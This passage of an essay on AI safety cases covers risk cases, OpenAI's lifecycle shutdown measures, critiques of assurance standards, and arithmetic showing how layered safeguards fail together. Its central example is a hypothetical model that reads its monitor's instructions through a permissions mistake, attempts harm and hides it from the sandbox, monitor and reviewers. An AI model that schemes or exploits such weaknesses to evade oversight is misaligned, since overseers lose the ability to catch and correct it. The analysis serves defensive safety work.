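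The dissent report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues recommend, in which outside experts argue that a system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Even so, the main team could leave out a hazard, as the engineers did with the Nimrod aircraft, and a dissenter could find it. A monitor is less likely to help with such a hazard, because the guidelines ask for monitoring that reliably catches known kinds of misbehaviour.

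OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and covers research, internal use and public release under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains models offline and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, it can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

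These measures limit how much a single exception can do, even if nobody predicted it. The limit depends on the model's speed. An agent that takes ten actions a second could take 350 in the 35 seconds after the order, plus whatever it did before anyone noticed a problem. That may be tolerable in an offline sandbox, but an agent with internet access could publish something in that time that nobody can take back.

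Rules also depend on the people who apply them. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company. He called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, and said that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the culture, not a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

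### How much assurance to require

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to adopt more of what safety engineers already do. They argue that current AI safety cases rest mostly on the developer having tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. They say no other safety-critical industry would accept this. Engineers in those industries build the case from the start of design until they retire the system, recording how each decision reduced a risk. Without such a process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used only to approve what a company has already decided to do. This criticism is persuasive when applied to exceptions, because a failure too rare to appear in the final tests might have been easier to prevent earlier, for example by changing the training data.

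Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that better process would be enough, even if a company had to halt development when outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing, as one proposal suggests. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He adds that a case about deployment doesn't cover theft of the model before release. As a stopgap, he would restrict the use of new models and computing power for AI research while people develop a science of risk assessment.

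Other sceptics expect companies to go ahead without a strong case. One forecaster put the chance that frontier companies would make high-assurance safety cases below 20% if AI came to outperform the best human experts in virtually all intellectual work within four years. Such a case would have to show that the model was not scheming and that its weights were secure against hackers working for the most capable governments. The forecaster did not expect any company to stop on its own for lack of one, because the pause could last years and leave less careful competitors ahead. For the same reason, the forecaster thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't stop.

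This is a forecast about what companies will do, and it doesn't show that a weaker case is good enough. If a company can't rule out catastrophic exceptions and builds the system anyway, the system may still have them. But the forecast matters to anyone designing a rule, because a requirement that companies would ignore, or satisfy only on paper, might do less good than a lower standard that they met.

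The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) takes a more gradual approach. It says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially as risks now arise during development. Rather than impose requirements, the institute hopes to work with companies to develop best practice, which could later inform formal standards.

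Long thinks this dispute reflects a wider disagreement about whether AI safety needs established engineering methods or new scientific discoveries about how intelligence works. If engineering methods are enough, a developer can improve a safety case by adding evidence and safeguards, but otherwise more evidence of the same kind may not reduce the main uncertainty.

### When layers fail together

The main defence of working with imperfect arguments comes from Buhl and colleagues, who say that a developer might be able to write a decent safety case by combining independent arguments, even if each has flaws. Anthropic's report and OpenAI's layers also rely on combination. As with M's filters, combining arguments or layers helps far less if they share a weakness.

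Suppose reviewers think there is a 3% chance that a model is scheming and want enough evidence to lower it to 0.25%, which means reducing the odds about twelvefold. Two independent tests that each reduce the odds fourfold would together reduce them sixteenfold, to a chance of about 0.2%. But if a scheming model that passed the first test would always pass the second, the second test adds no evidence and the chance stays at about 0.8%.

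Safeguards have the same problem. Suppose M causes serious harm only if four things happen in the same task: M attempts something harmful, the sandbox lets it through, the monitor misses it, and a human reviewer approves the result. If each happens in 1% of tasks and they are independent, all four happen together once in 100 million tasks.

Now suppose that in one task out of 1,000, a mistake in the file permissions lets M read the monitor's instructions and the reviewers' notes. In those tasks, M is much more likely to attempt harm and better at hiding it, so each of the four has a 50% chance of going wrong. All four then go wrong together in

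0.001 × 0.5⁴ = 0.0000625

of tasks, or one in 16,000. That is about 6,000 times the figure from simple multiplication. Each one could still go wrong in 1% of tasks overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

| | Rate from simple multiplication | Rate with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 16,000 |
| A fifth layer with the same weakness | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 32,000 |
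| Four layers, with the permissions mistake ten times rarer | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 160,000 |

By simple multiplication, a fifth layer makes harm 100 times rarer, but here it only halves the rate. Making the permissions mistake rarer helps five times as much as the extra layer, although simple multiplication would show no benefit from doing so. The repeated debates about each paper in Buhl and colleagues' sketch could have the same weakness, because if a trick always fools the checker, the paper will pass ten debates as easily as one.

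The file permissions problem that Bowman described was a real example of several parts of a safety case depending on the same thing. Anthropic found it by following each pathway through its actual systems. A developer could also test all the layers together. About 48,000 complete runs would have a 95% chance of revealing a joint failure that happens once in 16,000 runs, but a failure that happens once in 100 million would take about 300 million. The runs would have to use the real system, because a clean copy built for testing might not contain the permissions mistake.
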